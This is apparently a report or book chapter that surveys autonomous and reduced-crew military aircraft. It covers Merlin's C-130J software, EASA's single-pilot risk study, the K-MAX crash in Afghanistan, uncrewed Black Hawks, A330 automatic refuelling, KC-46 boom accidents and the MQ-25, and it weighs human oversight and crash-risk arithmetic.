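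As of November 2026, Merlin Pilot had not flown a C-130J. Merlin had not yet installed the system on the aircraft, and AVweb reported that the company had announced no date for a flight. In March, its chief technology officer still expected a first flight on a modified Hercules later in the year, according to Aviation Week's *Merlin Labs Completes First Review Of C-130J Autonomy Software* (2026). In June, Merlin passed its critical design review, which checks that a design is ready to build and test. A spokeswoman then told AIN that the next step was simulation with the real hardware connected to a simulated aircraft, followed by integration and ground tests, and then flights (*Merlin's Autonomous C-130J Passes Critical Design Review*, 2026).

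The November order mostly pays for preparation. According to Airforce Technology's *Merlin wins $8.9m contract to advance USSOCOM C-130J autonomy project*, engineers will tune the rules the software uses to move the controls, study how crews work with it and how it behaves when systems fail, and rehearse the flight tests in a simulator. They also need a provisional cybersecurity approval and an updated airworthiness plan for the government to review. A demonstration flight would therefore come well before any approval for ordinary squadrons to use the software.

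Merlin has experience on other aircraft. It did early work on a Twin Otter, a small twin-engined turboprop, in 2019, and it says that its software has made hundreds of autonomous flights, including one that landed a Caravan at Oshkosh, Wisconsin, in July 2026. In its June announcement, Merlin didn't say how many of the flights had a pilot ready to take over. The flights are decent evidence that the basic design works, but much weaker evidence that it could handle an engine fire on a C-130J, because the C-130J is a much heavier aircraft with different controls.

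George argues that common transports are the right place to start, because a large fleet will build up experience that developers can apply to more advanced aircraft. That seems right, although a company that learns quickly will keep changing its software, which makes its earlier flying hours less relevant.

### What the European study found

Civil aviation provides useful evidence on smaller crews. Aircraft manufacturers brought two ideas to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. In "single-pilot operations", as EASA defines them, one pilot is in control from take-off to landing, with no other pilot in the cockpit.

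EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study both. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) asked whether the first idea could be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit. The researchers first described how two pilots manage a flight today in scenarios such as an engine failure, a fire or a storm on the route. They then worked out what would change in each scenario if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier literature, interviews with industry, a large survey and two experiments in high-fidelity simulators. They studied fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (the grogginess that follows waking) in an Airbus A320 simulator, and normal flight and failures in an A350 simulator.

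The lone pilot's shift in these experiments lasted 150 minutes, from the moment the other pilot left the cockpit until that pilot had woken up, recovered and received a briefing. For the first 15 minutes after waking, the returning pilot was not allowed to touch anything or join in decisions. European guidance already lets a pilot nap in the cockpit, but for no more than 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

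Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. Four problems seem most relevant to a military transport:

- **A pilot who collapses.** One simulation study suggested that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are less reliable than a colleague, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. Software could look for strange control inputs instead, but a pilot in cruise may make no inputs for a long time.
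- **A pilot who has just woken up.** Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, more than twice the recovery period in the experiments. Most participants in one experiment found it hard to stick even to the fixed period. Several called it unrealistic, particularly if the pilot who had been asleep was the captain.
- **Mistakes that nobody catches.** During a simulated medical emergency, one lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to. The error survived until the other pilot came back and they went through the decision together.
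- **The toilet.** Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, which is less than the length of the shift. A pilot who can't wait has to leave the controls to someone who may still be half asleep.

Some results look better for smaller crews. In the A320 simulator, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo shift as they did otherwise. But the fire broke out when the second pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit, so the experiment didn't test how a lone pilot would handle one. Only a few pilots took part, and they said they found it hard to work as a team again.

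The conclusion does not go as far as saying that one pilot is less safe than two, because the manufacturers didn't give the researchers enough detail to judge how well the systems meant to support the lone pilot would work. EASA limits the finding to current cockpit designs. It now plans to develop and evaluate new cockpit technology with two pilots aboard, and to reconsider smaller crews only if that technology proves effective. Flying the whole way with a single pilot looks harder to justify, since there would be no second pilot aboard who could be woken to help.

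The problems of unchecked mistakes and pilot incapacitation also apply to the C-130J. Incapacitation is a greater concern in war because the enemy may be shooting at the cockpit. Software that can land the aircraft by itself would help, perhaps more than any device for detecting that the pilot is unconscious. Boredom is less applicable. Pilots in the A320 simulator were bored during their solo shifts, whereas Merlin's mission commander would be busy with other work and may miss a fault because of distraction. The civil concept also allows a solo shift to begin only when the crew foresee no weather or other outside circumstance that would force them to end it. A cargo flight across the Atlantic can often meet that condition, but a special operations flight into defended airspace rarely will.

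The benefits also differ between airlines and air forces. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic gain for airlines unless the limits on pilots' working hours change. An air force sets its own limits, and Merlin is aiming for flights of more than 40 hours in its parallel work on tankers.

### Does war change the calculation?

A military planner can reply that an airliner is the wrong comparison. An airline that can't prove a smaller crew is safe can keep two pilots and lose only some money. In a war, the alternative to a risky flight may be a truck convoy on a mined road, or a unit that runs out of ammunition. Vice Admiral David Architzel, the head of the US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), made a similar argument for cargo drones in 2012. He said that eliminating even part of a convoy removes the possibility of someone dying from a roadside bomb, according to NAVAIR's *Marines find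 first deployed cargo unmanned aerial system ‘reliable’*.

Architzel was talking about an aircraft with nobody aboard, and the argument doesn't transfer automatically to a smaller crew. Suppose that $n$ people fly in a transport with a full crew, and that the aircraft crashes and kills all of them with probability $p$ per flight. Without one of the pilots, $n-1$ people fly and the probability becomes $p'$. Expected deaths aboard fall only if

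$$p'(n-1) < p\,n, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{p'}{p} < \frac{n}{n-1}$$

A cargo flight with two pilots and a loadmaster has three people aboard, so removing a pilot reduces expected deaths as long as the risk of a crash rises by less than 50%. If the aircraft also carries 60 soldiers, that limit falls to about 1.6%. An air force could therefore sensibly use the smaller crew to carry ammunition but not troops, even with the same aircraft and software.

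The formula leaves out the fact that the pilot who stays behind can fly another aircraft, which matters to a service short of pilots, and that a failed delivery can cost lives on the ground. Software might also prevent more crashes than the second pilot would have, which would make everyone aboard safer. But nobody has flown Merlin Pilot on a C-130J, so there is no measured value of $p'$. The argument that "war is different" is a reason to accept a known risk for a known benefit, but the risk here is still unknown.

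### K-MAX in Afghanistan

The US Marine Corps has already used an uncrewed transport in a war. The American manufacturer Kaman built the K-MAX helicopter for logging. Lockheed Martin adapted it to fly with or without a pilot, either under remote control or by itself, using satellite navigation to reach a given destination. According to Helicopters Magazine's *U.S. Marines trail-blazing K-MAX returns home* (2014), two arrived in Afghanistan in November 2011 for a planned six-month assessment. On 17 December, one carried about 1,600 kg of food and supplies from Camp Dwyer to a small outpost. The Marines used the type until 2014.

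The Marines who ran the trial supplied the figures for the first six months. NAVAIR reports that the helicopters flew 485 sorties totalling 525 hours, all at night, and were fully ready for missions 90% of the time. They flew in rain and dust that grounded other helicopters. The U.S. Marine Corps' *3d MAW Fwd explores the use of unmanned helicopters* reports roughly 400 missions and more than 590 tonnes of cargo after five months, or about 1.5 tonnes a mission.

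The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2014), claims that the helicopters carried more than 4.5 million pounds of cargo (about 2,040 tonnes) over the whole deployment, in "thousands" of delivery missions. At 1.5 tonnes per mission, this would take fewer than 1,400 missions. Either later loads were lighter or the company counted missions differently, so the tonnage is probably the better measure of what the helicopters achieved.

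The K-MAX flew without a crew but still needed people on the ground. A pilot had to climb in to shut it down after a flight and start it again before the next one, because nobody could switch it off remotely. Operators followed each mission from a base. Their control software was deliberately simple, and the officer in charge thought his highly trained crews could have handled much more control over the aircraft.

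On 5 June 2013 a K-MAX crashed while delivering food rations to an outpost in Helmand province. It was flying in autonomous mode, without input from a pilot, according to a Marine spokesman quoted in KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013). According to the crash report, which Lamoth obtained for the Washington Post (*Why pilots couldn’t stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing*, 2014), the Marine lieutenant in command and the Lockheed contractors operating the helicopter expected a headwind of about 24 km/h at the landing zone. The helicopter met a tailwind instead and became unstable, and its load, about 900 kg of rations in a net hung beneath it, began to swing. The operators tried to let the helicopter turn into the wind, but the swinging got worse until it pulled the aircraft down onto the landing zone. The crash injured nobody but wrecked the $11.1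 million helicopter.

Military investigators found that the crash was preventable. They faulted the operators for intervening too late, and said Americans near the landing zone should have sent an updated weather report and warned the operators that the helicopter was out of control.

This is a clear case of a human on the loop who could not do the job. The operators had the authority to intervene and did, but they could not feel the aircraft begin to shake, as a pilot in the cockpit would have, or see what Marines on the ground could see. Blaming them for being slow is partly fair, but a faster operator would still have depended on a weather report that nobody sent. A more robust design would let the helicopter measure the wind and the swing of its load and break off the approach by itself when either passes a limit. Run-time assurance relies on simple checks like this.

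The Marines sent a replacement and continued operations. If most missions lasted about an hour, as they did in the first deployment, one crash in the whole period suggests a rate of roughly one per few thousand flight hours, although a single crash is too little to estimate a rate with confidence. That rate would be appalling for a troop transport, but the Marines were willing to accept that risk for a helicopter that carried rations at night and spared them some of their convoys.

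### Black Hawks without a crew

The K-MAX was a specialised lifting helicopter, and the US military had only a few. The UH-60 Black Hawk is the US Army's standard utility helicopter, so a kit that makes Black Hawks optionally piloted could affect far more flights. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, paid for such a kit. Sikorsky, the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that makes the Black Hawk, supplied the kit's autonomy software, MATRIX.

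On 5 February 2022, a converted Black Hawk flew for 30 minutes over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody aboard, and it flew again two days later, according to DARPA's *ALIAS equipped Black Hawk helicopter completes first uninhabited flight* (2022). In a later summary, DARPA says the system handled everything from the pre-flight checks to the landing and responded to simulated failures. Those failures made it a better test than a smooth demonstration would have been, but engineers choose simulated failures in advance, and nobody had planned for the tailwind that brought down the K-MAX.

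That October, Sikorsky and DARPA flew the helicopter three times at an Army exercise in Arizona, for 2.4 hours in all. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Demonstrate Future Battlefield Logistics Missions with Autonomous Utility Helicopter* (2022) describes the flights. On one, the helicopter carried 400 units of real and simulated blood for 133 km, dropping to 61 metres above the ground to hide in a valley. On another, it carried a load of nearly 1,200 kg on a 12-metre sling. As it approached the landing site, where a threat was simulated nearby, a person on the ground took control with a tablet and a secure radio. The operator ordered the helicopter to release its load, land at a second site, pick up a manikin representing a casualty and fly to a field hospital.

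The operator in that test gave orders such as "land there" instead of steering. People give MATRIX a goal, and the flight computer works out the route from the distance and the terrain. AVweb's *Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk* reports that in a later exercise, Northern Strike, a soldier who wasn't an aviator directed a Black Hawk by tablet. This saves training, but the person in charge may not recognise a dangerous approach, and even an experienced K-MAX crew failed to recognise one in time.

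In March 2026 the Army took delivery of its own optionally piloted Black Hawk, the H-60Mx, which it will use as a flying laboratory. The U.S. Department of War calls the technology "a reliable system, ready for formal military evaluation", but the evaluation is supposed to establish whether it is reliable, including how the helicopter copes with poor visibility. The Army also plans to cut thousands of aviation jobs in the 2026 and 2027 fiscal years while it expands its use of autonomous systems, so it will make some staffing decisions before it has the evaluation results.

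Other companies are also converting Black Hawks. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Near Earth Autonomy's tests in Tennessee included autonomous landings, terrain following and mission changes that people ordered remotely.

Sikorsky has gone further and removed the cockpit. Its U-Hawk has doors and a ramp where the pilots used to sit, which the company says gives 25% more room for cargo. Defense Daily's *Sikorsky’s Unmanned U-Hawk Enters Flight Test Program, Sees ‘More Interest’ From Marines* covers its move into flight testing in October 2026, but The Vanguard USA's *Sikorsky's cockpitless U-Hawk enters flight test program* cites a report from the same week that the prototype had yet to fly and that nobody had publicly announced a contract for it. Sikorsky had earlier aimed to begin flight tests by the middle of the year.

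Without a cockpit, the aircraft can't carry a pilot to take over during early tests, so Sikorsky has to rely on what it learned from other aircraft. MATRIX has flown more than 1,000 hours on over 20 platforms. Even 1,000 hours without a crash on one unchanged aircraft would show, with 95% confidence, only that it crashes less than about once in 330 hours.

The U-Hawk also raises an export question that a crewed Black Hawk doesn't. It can lift about four tonnes on its hook and, by Sikorsky's figures, fly more than 1,600 nautical miles (almost 3,000 km) without a load. It would almost certainly exceed the Category I thresholds of the Missile Technology Control Regime.

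### Small aeroplanes, and a patient aboard

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is automating light cargo aeroplanes such as the Cessna 208. FLYING reports that the US Air Force has bought the company's system, which Reliable says will soon go on deployments in the Pacific. The purchase shows that the Air Force is interested, but not how well the system performs.

Merlin plans to demonstrate medical evacuation with the same type of aircraft, a Caravan, under a $500,000 contract from US Africa Command. In the demonstration, planned for Morocco early in the 2027 fiscal year, the aircraft is to take off by itself, fly to a remote site, pick up a simulated patient and fly back, without depending on a pilot aboard or on continuous control from the ground. The aim is to evacuate wounded soldiers and civilians from places with few hospitals and poor communications.

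Officials may leave aircrew out of the risk assessment for an uncrewed aircraft, but it would make no sense to leave out a real patient on board, who can't take over the controls and may not be able to consent to the flight. Even so, the wartime argument is most persuasive here. A one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing is well worth taking if the patient would otherwise bleed to death at the roadside, but it may not be if a crewed helicopter could arrive 20 minutes later. The software's risk is the same in both cases, so someone has to judge the alternative each time.

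### Who can call off a flight

On a C-130J with a reduced crew, the remaining pilot can divert the aircraft or abandon the landing without asking anyone, using controls that an enemy cannot jam. On an uncrewed aircraft, either a remote operator must make these decisions over a data link, which can be jammed, or the onboard software must be authorized to make them.

The Arizona flights gave control of the helicopter to the person at the landing site, through a tablet. That person can see whether there is gunfire, which a commander 100 km away can't, but may know nothing about a storm on the route or another aircraft nearby. A distant operator has the opposite problem, as the K-MAX crash showed. It seems wise to let either of them stop a landing and to require more than one person's agreement to override a stop. The tablet also needs strong authentication, since anyone who captured a working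 one could order the helicopter to bring its cargo to them.

Jamming is harder to deal with. Merlin says that its Caravan will continue along an authorised route if it loses communications. This protects the mission against an enemy who only wants to disrupt it, but it also means that nobody can call the aircraft back if the enemy has just overrun the landing zone. A designer could instead have the aircraft land only if someone at the site has confirmed within the last few minutes that it is safe. That would put a human in the loop for the landing, but an enemy with a cheap jammer could then turn back every delivery.

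Neither default is right for every cargo. If a flight turns back, people waiting for rations go hungry for a night, but people waiting for blood or ammunition may die. If ammunition lands among the enemy, they may use it to kill the people who were waiting for it. A commander should therefore choose the default before each flight, based on its cargo and landing zone. The software then carries out a decision a person made in advance, which is about as much human control as a jammed aircraft can have.

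An uncrewed transport is about as dangerous to people under its route as a crewed one of the same weight and reliability. But cargo helicopters end each flight close to the people they are supplying, often with a heavy load swinging underneath. Keeping the landing zone clear until the load is down takes almost no effort.

### Profile

| | C-130J with Merlin Pilot (planned) | Uncrewed cargo helicopter |
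|---|---|---|
| Control of flight | Software flies from take-off to landing; a pilot aboard can take over | Software flies to a destination that people set; an operator can redirect it while the link works |
| Control of the mission task | The crew decide where to go and whether to continue | People choose the cargo and the landing site; in the Arizona test, an operator ordered the release of the load |
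| Control of any weapon | None in the transport role; weapons policy matters if a transport releases missiles | None in the transport role; the same exception applies |
| Worst credible failure | A crash that kills everyone aboard, possibly dozens of troops | A crash into people at the landing zone, or the death of a casualty aboard |
| Rules | Military airworthiness, airspace rules, permission to enter foreign territory | The same, plus missile-technology export controls on the larger types |

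## Crewed tankers with automated refuelling

Many tankers can carry passengers or cargo like transports, but refuelling also requires another aircraft to fly close behind them. On one type of tanker, software can now perform the most delicate part of refuelling while an operator watches.

### Two ways to pass fuel

A refuelling boom is a rigid pipe hinged under the tanker's tail. An operator steers it using small control surfaces, and an inner tube slides out towards the receiver, the aircraft taking the fuel. The receiver's pilot holds position behind and slightly below the tanker while the operator puts the nozzle into a receptacle on the receiver. In probe-and-drogue refuelling, the tanker trails a flexible hose with a basket, called a drogue, at the end, and the receiver's pilot steers a probe into it. US Air Force aircraft generally use the boom, while the US Navy and many allies use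 the drogue, according to *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

In boom refuelling, most of the precise steering happens on the tanker, so engineers can automate it there and leave the receivers unchanged. The receiver does the steering when a drogue is used, so each type of receiver would need its own automation.

Refuelling is most dangerous during contact, when a steel pipe connects two aircraft that normally stay far apart. Both may be flying at more than 500 km/h, but a difference in speed of half a metre per second is enough to cause an accident. The Aviationist's *Airbus, Singapore Air Force Demonstrate Night Automatic Aerial Refueling With A330 MRTT* (2024) describes an incident off the Dutch coast in which radio listeners heard an F-16 pilot report "a chunk taken out of its spine" after a breakaway from an American tanker.

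Contact between two large aircraft is harder in some ways. A heavy receiver responds slowly to its controls, and the air it pushes ahead can disturb the tanker, so one pilot's correction may move both aircraft. More people are also at risk, since an Airbus A330 tanker can carry 280 passengers. Air forces accept the danger because a tanker that can take on fuel in flight can go farther or stay up longer.

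### How the A330 MRTT's system makes contact

The A330 Multi Role Tanker Transport (MRTT) is a military version of the Airbus airliner. Its operator sits in the cockpit behind the pilots and works from a camera picture, with 3D goggles for depth. Airbus has added software, called A3R, that can fly the boom. Airbus described the method in Airbus (2018) and Airbus (2020), and a contact goes roughly as follows:

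1. The receiver's pilot approaches, following signal lights on the tanker. The operator flies the boom by hand at this stage, then activates the automatic system.
2. Software processes the camera images to locate the receptacle and the tip of the boom. The receiver needs no extra equipment.
3. The flight control software moves the boom to keep its tip in line with the receptacle, to within a couple of centimetres.
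4. The software keeps checking the alignment and how steadily the receiver is flying. When both are good enough, it extends the inner tube, makes contact and starts the fuel.
5. On the command to disconnect, it retracts the tube and flies the boom clear.

In the 2018 version, the operator could also extend the tube by hand or let the software hold it at a set distance from the receiver. Airbus (2020) says the system can disconnect and move the boom away by itself if the receiver becomes unsteady or something on the tanker fails. The company's brochure *A330 MRTT Automatic Air to Air Refuelling* (2026) adds that the operator can always take back manual control.

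This puts the operator on the loop, at about level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and makes the automation "supervised" in the FAA's terms. The receiver's pilot is a second safeguard and can back away without waiting for the tanker. But the operator and the software rely on the same cameras, so if glare hides the receptacle, both lose sight of it and only the receiver's pilot still has an independent view.

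### Testing and certification

Airbus's A310 test tanker made seven automatic contacts with an Australian A330 tanker on one flight in June 2018. In early 2020 it made 120 with a Portuguese F-16 during 45 flight hours. These were "dry" contacts, in which no fuel passed.

Singapore's air force joined the programme in 2020 and supplied both a tanker and receivers. In trials there in early 2021, the system made 88 contacts and transferred nearly 30 tonnes of fuel, according to Airbus' *Tanking goes automatic* (2021). Airbus expected certification by the end of 2021. Spain's National Institute for Aerospace Technology (INTA) certified the system in July 2022, but only for daylight, as Airbus (2022) reported. The cleared receivers were F-16s and other A330 tankers.

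The largest campaign came in August 2023, when a Singaporean tanker made more than 500 automatic contacts in three weeks, with and without transferring fuel. Airbus (2023) says the contacts, supervised by INTA, covered the full range of refuelling conditions for the F-15SG, Singapore's version of the F-15E fighter. The crews also collected data at night. In February 2026, INTA approved the system for day and night use, and Airbus (2026) named Singapore's 112 Squadron as its first operator.

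The four campaigns add up to about 715 contacts. Even if none caused an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as about one in 240 contacts (at 95% confidence), and a tanker can make that many contacts in a fortnight. The number of times an operator had to step in would be a better measure of how closely someone needs to watch, but the totals don't include it.

The approval covers automated refuelling of Singapore's F-16s and F-15SGs by day and night, according to *Airbus, Singapore Fully Certify A3R Capability On A330 MRTT* (Chen, 2026). Chen doesn't list the A330 among the receivers cleared for night refuelling, although INTA had cleared it for daylight in 2022. Airbus and INTA must add each further type to the software, which takes work because receptacles sit in different places. DSTA, Singapore's defence technology agency, expected the boom to behave differently near an F-15SG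 because its receptacle is off-centre. Existing tankers need physical changes as well as new software, though Airbus plans to build the necessary fittings into its next version, the A330 MRTT+.

### Guiding the receiver as well

A3R still depends on a pilot in the receiving aircraft to hold it steady. In a separate project, Auto'Mate, Airbus tried to automate that job too by having the tanker's system guide uncrewed aircraft into position.

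On 21 March 2023, an A310 tanker flew over the Gulf of Cadiz while four DT-25 target drones took off one after another from a test centre near Huelva. Controllers on the ground handed each drone over to the tanker, whose system then steered it without human input to a minimum distance of about 45 metres (Airbus, 2023). In November, the system controlled three real drones and two simulated ones, and the refuelling was also simulated (Airbus, 2023). A photograph caption in Osborne's *Auto’Mate Flight Trials Advance Airbus Aerial Refueling Road Map* gives the closest approach as 80 feet, or about 24 metres.

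The trials made useful progress by showing that a tanker can gather and steer several drones, but they did not show that it can refuel one. Airbus combined cameras, satellite positioning and laser ranging to measure the distance between the aircraft. Those measurements must become far more precise over the last 24 metres, where the tanker's wake has more effect and there is less time to escape.

Airbus says the technology could eventually remove the need for an operator on the tanker and a pilot in the receiver. The receiver's pilot now provides an independent view, which would also be lost. An uncrewed receiver would need its own way to detect a bad approach and break off, especially if its link to the tanker failed and it could not receive instructions.

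### The KC-46 and its cameras

Boeing's KC-46A Pegasus shows what can go wrong when an operator depends on a machine for information. The operator on the older KC-135 looks through a window in the tail. The KC-46 replaces that window with the Remote Vision System, in which cameras at the tail feed a 3D display for an operator near the front. Boeing meant the cameras to do better than a window, according to Defense One's *KC-46 boom-vision upgrade slips to summer 2027* (2025). Infrared cameras can help at night, and Singapore's operators prefer theirs to the lights they used on their old KC-135s.

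The KC-46's vision system has produced an unreliable picture in some lighting conditions, which has made the boom harder to guide. GAO's auditors warned in 2019 that this could damage the aircraft being refuelled. A scrape on a stealth aircraft's surface may make the aircraft visible to radar. In February 2026, Air Force officials still reported two critical deficiencies in the vision system and one in the boom.

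The replacement, RVS 2.0, will have colour cameras with much higher resolution, larger screens, a more accurate viewing geometry and a rangefinder, according to Shephard's *USAF braces for new KC-46 delay as RVS 2.0 troubles persist*. In 2022, the Air Force expected it in October 2025, but by 2025 the date had slipped to summer 2027. Under the current plan, described in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Boeing accelerate KC-46 upgrades to target readiness*, installations will begin in early 2028 and converting the fleet will take seven years instead of 13. If work starts on time, some crews will use the old system until about 2035.

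Stars and Stripes (2026) reported in June that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink had told senators the Air Force believed it had fixed the system. That can be true only of the new design, because installation across the fleet has not begun. The design also warrants caution. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* (2022) urged the Air Force to test a prototype in realistic conditions before approving the design or soon afterwards, and warned that immature technology could cause further delays. The Air Force disagreed with the recommendation, and further delays did follow.

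### Five seconds over the Atlantic

Besides a clear picture, a boom operator needs to know how hard the nozzle is pressing against the receiver, which no camera shows. On 15 October 2022, a KC-46 was refuelling an F-15E near Newfoundland when the nozzle jammed in the fighter's receptacle. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025) reconstructs what happened from the boom's computer data.

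Shortly before the accident, the tanker's pilot reduced engine power to stay below the boom's speed limit, without telling the boom operator or the fighter pilot. The KC-46 also has a known "stiff boom" fault, which means a receiving aircraft has to push unusually hard to slide the boom's inner tube inwards. The fighter was therefore already using extra power when the tanker slowed.

| Seconds from disconnect | Event |
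|---|---|
| About −3 | The fighter starts to close on the tanker, reaching about half a metre per second |
| 0 | The boom's software automatically releases the latch that holds the nozzle |
| 0.1 | The operator accidentally pulls the control stick while telling the fighter to move back, which presses the nozzle against the receptacle |
| 0.5 | The operator orders a breakaway, an emergency separation |
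| 0.9 | The force exceeds the sensor's limit of 2,400 pounds, roughly the weight of a small car |
| 4.2 | The nozzle comes free and the boom springs upwards |
| 4.9 | The boom hits the tanker's tail |

The operator didn't realise he was moving the stick. Two degrees of movement can put about 500 pounds of force on the nozzle, and the radio and disconnect switches are on the same stick. A "HI-LOAD" warning appeared on the screen for 1.3 seconds, then disappeared because the force exceeded the sensor's range. Neither the operator nor a colleague at the next station noticed it. Testers had already complained that the warning had too little contrast against the camera picture and was outside the operator's direct view.

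Software made the final seconds worse. As the boom sprang up, the control program acted to slow it, which might have reduced the damage. But another part of the system detected that the boom had exceeded a safety limit of 25 degrees per second and switched the controls off, so the boom hit the tail uncontrolled.

The investigators concluded that the operator could not reasonably have recognised and corrected his own input in 4.9 seconds. The simulator he had trained on could not reproduce a jammed nozzle or display the warning. Nobody was hurt, and the damage came to $8.3 million.

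Control of the KC-46's boom is already partly automatic. While the nozzle is connected, software moves the boom to follow the receiver and relieve the force on the boom. The operator flies it before and after contact. The accident happened at the handover, when the latch had opened but the nozzle was still inside the receptacle. Airbus's system also automates the separation, which should remove accidental stick movements by the operator at that point. It would still have to handle a jammed nozzle, and an operator who took back control too early could reintroduce the problem. The A330's boom doesn't let its operator feel the contact either, as one operator explained in *RSAF's tanker in the sky is fully operational*, an article from Singapore's defence ministry.

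Similar accidents followed in November 2022, August 2024 and July 2025. Investigators have divided the blame differently each time. They blamed the boom's control system for the October 2022 accident but mainly blamed the crews in 2024 and 2025, according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force faults crew in second tanker accident that tore off boom*. Some evidence supports blaming crews. In November 2022, the operator returned the controls to neutral after the breakaway order, and only the nozzle broke, which cost about $103,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Boom Blamed for 3 Refueling Mishaps*. In 2024, the operator had tried to connect outside the permitted area.

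Still, four nozzles have jammed in three years, all during attempts to refuel fighters, which suggests that the design turns ordinary mistakes into expensive ones. The new cameras won't fix the stiff boom, so Boeing is redesigning a separate part to do that. In the meantime, Air Mobility Command, which runs the tanker fleet, has given crews more training and enlarged the refuelling envelope from six feet to ten, according to its *KC-46A aircraft accident investigations released*. If all four extra feet lie in the direction of the approaching fighter, they add about 2.3 seconds to the previous 4.9 at the closing speed of October 2022. That is a decent improvement, but it still leaves little time for someone who first has to work out what is wrong.

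### Smaller tanker crews

Singapore has cut its A330 crews from four people to three by reassigning tasks, and DSTA says other countries can adopt the arrangement as standard. In October 2022, the US Air Force tried a smaller crew on a KC-46, with one pilot and one boom operator doing the work of the usual two pilots and an operator. An instructor pilot was aboard as a safety observer.

The observer was a sensible precaution but limits what the trial can show, because a pilot who knows that another pilot can step in isn't in the same position as one who is really alone. The case for a two-person crew is that a wartime commander with the same number of pilots could launch more tankers or get them off a threatened airfield sooner.

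The main objection is that during refuelling the operator has to concentrate on the boom while a second aircraft flies a few metres away, so the pilot has nobody free to catch a mistake. The accident near Newfoundland, on an aircraft with ten people aboard, gives an idea of the workload. The boom strike damaged a hydraulic system, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot took manual control and re-engaged the autopilot, while others worked through seven fault messages and later telephoned Boeing for advice.

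The arithmetic for reducing crew size is also less favourable in refuelling than in transport, because an accident can kill the receiver's crew too. With three people on the tanker and two in an F-15E, removing one tanker pilot reduces expected deaths only if the risk of an accident that kills everyone on both aircraft rises by less than 25%. If only the tanker's crew were at risk, the limit would be 50%. A commander might accept the extra risk to save tankers from a missile attack, but there seems to be little reason to accept it on a training flight.

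The Air Force has also given Merlin, which is adapting its flight software to the C-130J, a 19-month contract to explore automating the pilots' work on tankers such as the KC-135. According to FLYING, the goals are longer missions and eventually flights with nobody aboard. Merlin is also working with GE Aerospace to fit a pilot-assistance system during an upgrade of the KC-135's cockpit.

The KC-135 entered service in 1957 but still makes up most of the US Air Force's tanker fleet. In March 2026 the Air Force had 373 KC-135s and 103 KC-46s, and officials expect to keep flying the KC-135 until at least 2050. Software that only flew the aircraft would not replace the whole crew, because an operator at the tail window still has to work the boom. An uncrewed KC-135 would need cameras, automatic boom control and some way to break off refuelling when either fails. It would otherwise have to use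 a hose and drogue, which leaves the precise steering to the receiving aircraft. The US Navy has chosen a hose and drogue for its uncrewed tanker, the MQ-25.

### Profile

| | A330 MRTT with A3R | KC-46A |
|---|---|---|
| Control of flight | Two pilots, with an autopilot | Two pilots, with an autopilot |
| Control of the mission task | Software can fly the boom, make contact and separate; an operator starts it, watches and can take over | An operator flies the boom before and after contact; software follows the receiver during contact and can disconnect by itself |
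| Control of any weapon | None | None |
| Worst credible failure | A collision that destroys both aircraft and kills everyone aboard | The same; a broken boom could also fall on people below |
| Rules | Military airworthiness, with clearance for each type of receiver; airspace rules; permission to enter foreign territory | The same |

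## The MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker

The US Navy's MQ-25A Stingray is an uncrewed jet tanker that will fly from aircraft carriers. The Navy's F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters now refuel other carrier aircraft by hose and drogue, which wears out the fighters and keeps them away from combat missions. The Navy's target is for the MQ-25A to deliver at least 14,000 pounds of fuel (about 6.4 tonnes) at a distance of 500 nautical miles (926 km), according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026). A Super Hornet can deliver about as much, so the main benefit to the Navy will be having more fighters available for combat missions.

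Boeing builds the aircraft, and Lockheed Martin supplies the main software for its control station, the MD-5. The Navy has to make the two work with each other and with the ship.

### What the operators control

The Navy calls the operators "air vehicle pilots". They sit at consoles on a carrier or ashore, and the Navy is also buying a mobile station for carriers that lack the full installation. Báo Mới's *UAV MQ-25 Mỹ không có phi công*, a Vietnamese article based on information from Boeing, describes how the operators work. They set the route and waypoints before the flight. The aircraft flies the route on their command, while its software manages the engine, navigation and flight controls. The operators watch, and can change or call off the mission.

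The Navy's account of the first flight, *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (DVIDS, 2026), says the pilots "controlled the aircraft", while Boeing (2026) says they sent it commands and then monitored it. Both can be true, since the operators control where the aircraft goes and the software flies it there. People are therefore in the loop for the plan but only on the loop, as supervisors, during the flying. If they can't move the control surfaces from the console, the FAA's framework would class the flying as "autonomous".

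### One sortie

No MQ-25 has yet taken off from or landed on a carrier, so the description of those stages below is based on its design and on trials of other aircraft.

A sortie starts on a crowded carrier deck, where the crew direct pilots with hand signals. The MQ-25 has no pilot to follow them, so in December 2021, aboard the USS George H.W. Bush, an operator on the deck steered Boeing's prototype, T1, with a handheld controller. Moving around the deck may be the most manual part of the sortie. The production aircraft has taxied by itself at an airport, but an airport leaves far more room for error than a carrier deck.

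The deck crew then attach the aircraft to the catapult, and people decide when to launch it. For a few seconds after launch, the software flies the aircraft without human control. If it mishandles the climb away from the ship, an operator will hardly have time to notice before the aircraft hits the water.

In transit the aircraft follows its loaded route, and the operators can send a new one if, for example, the fighters are late. At the rendezvous a tanker normally flies a steady pattern at an agreed height and speed, and the receivers come to it. The operators' main job at this stage is to move the pattern if weather or an enemy makes the location unsuitable.

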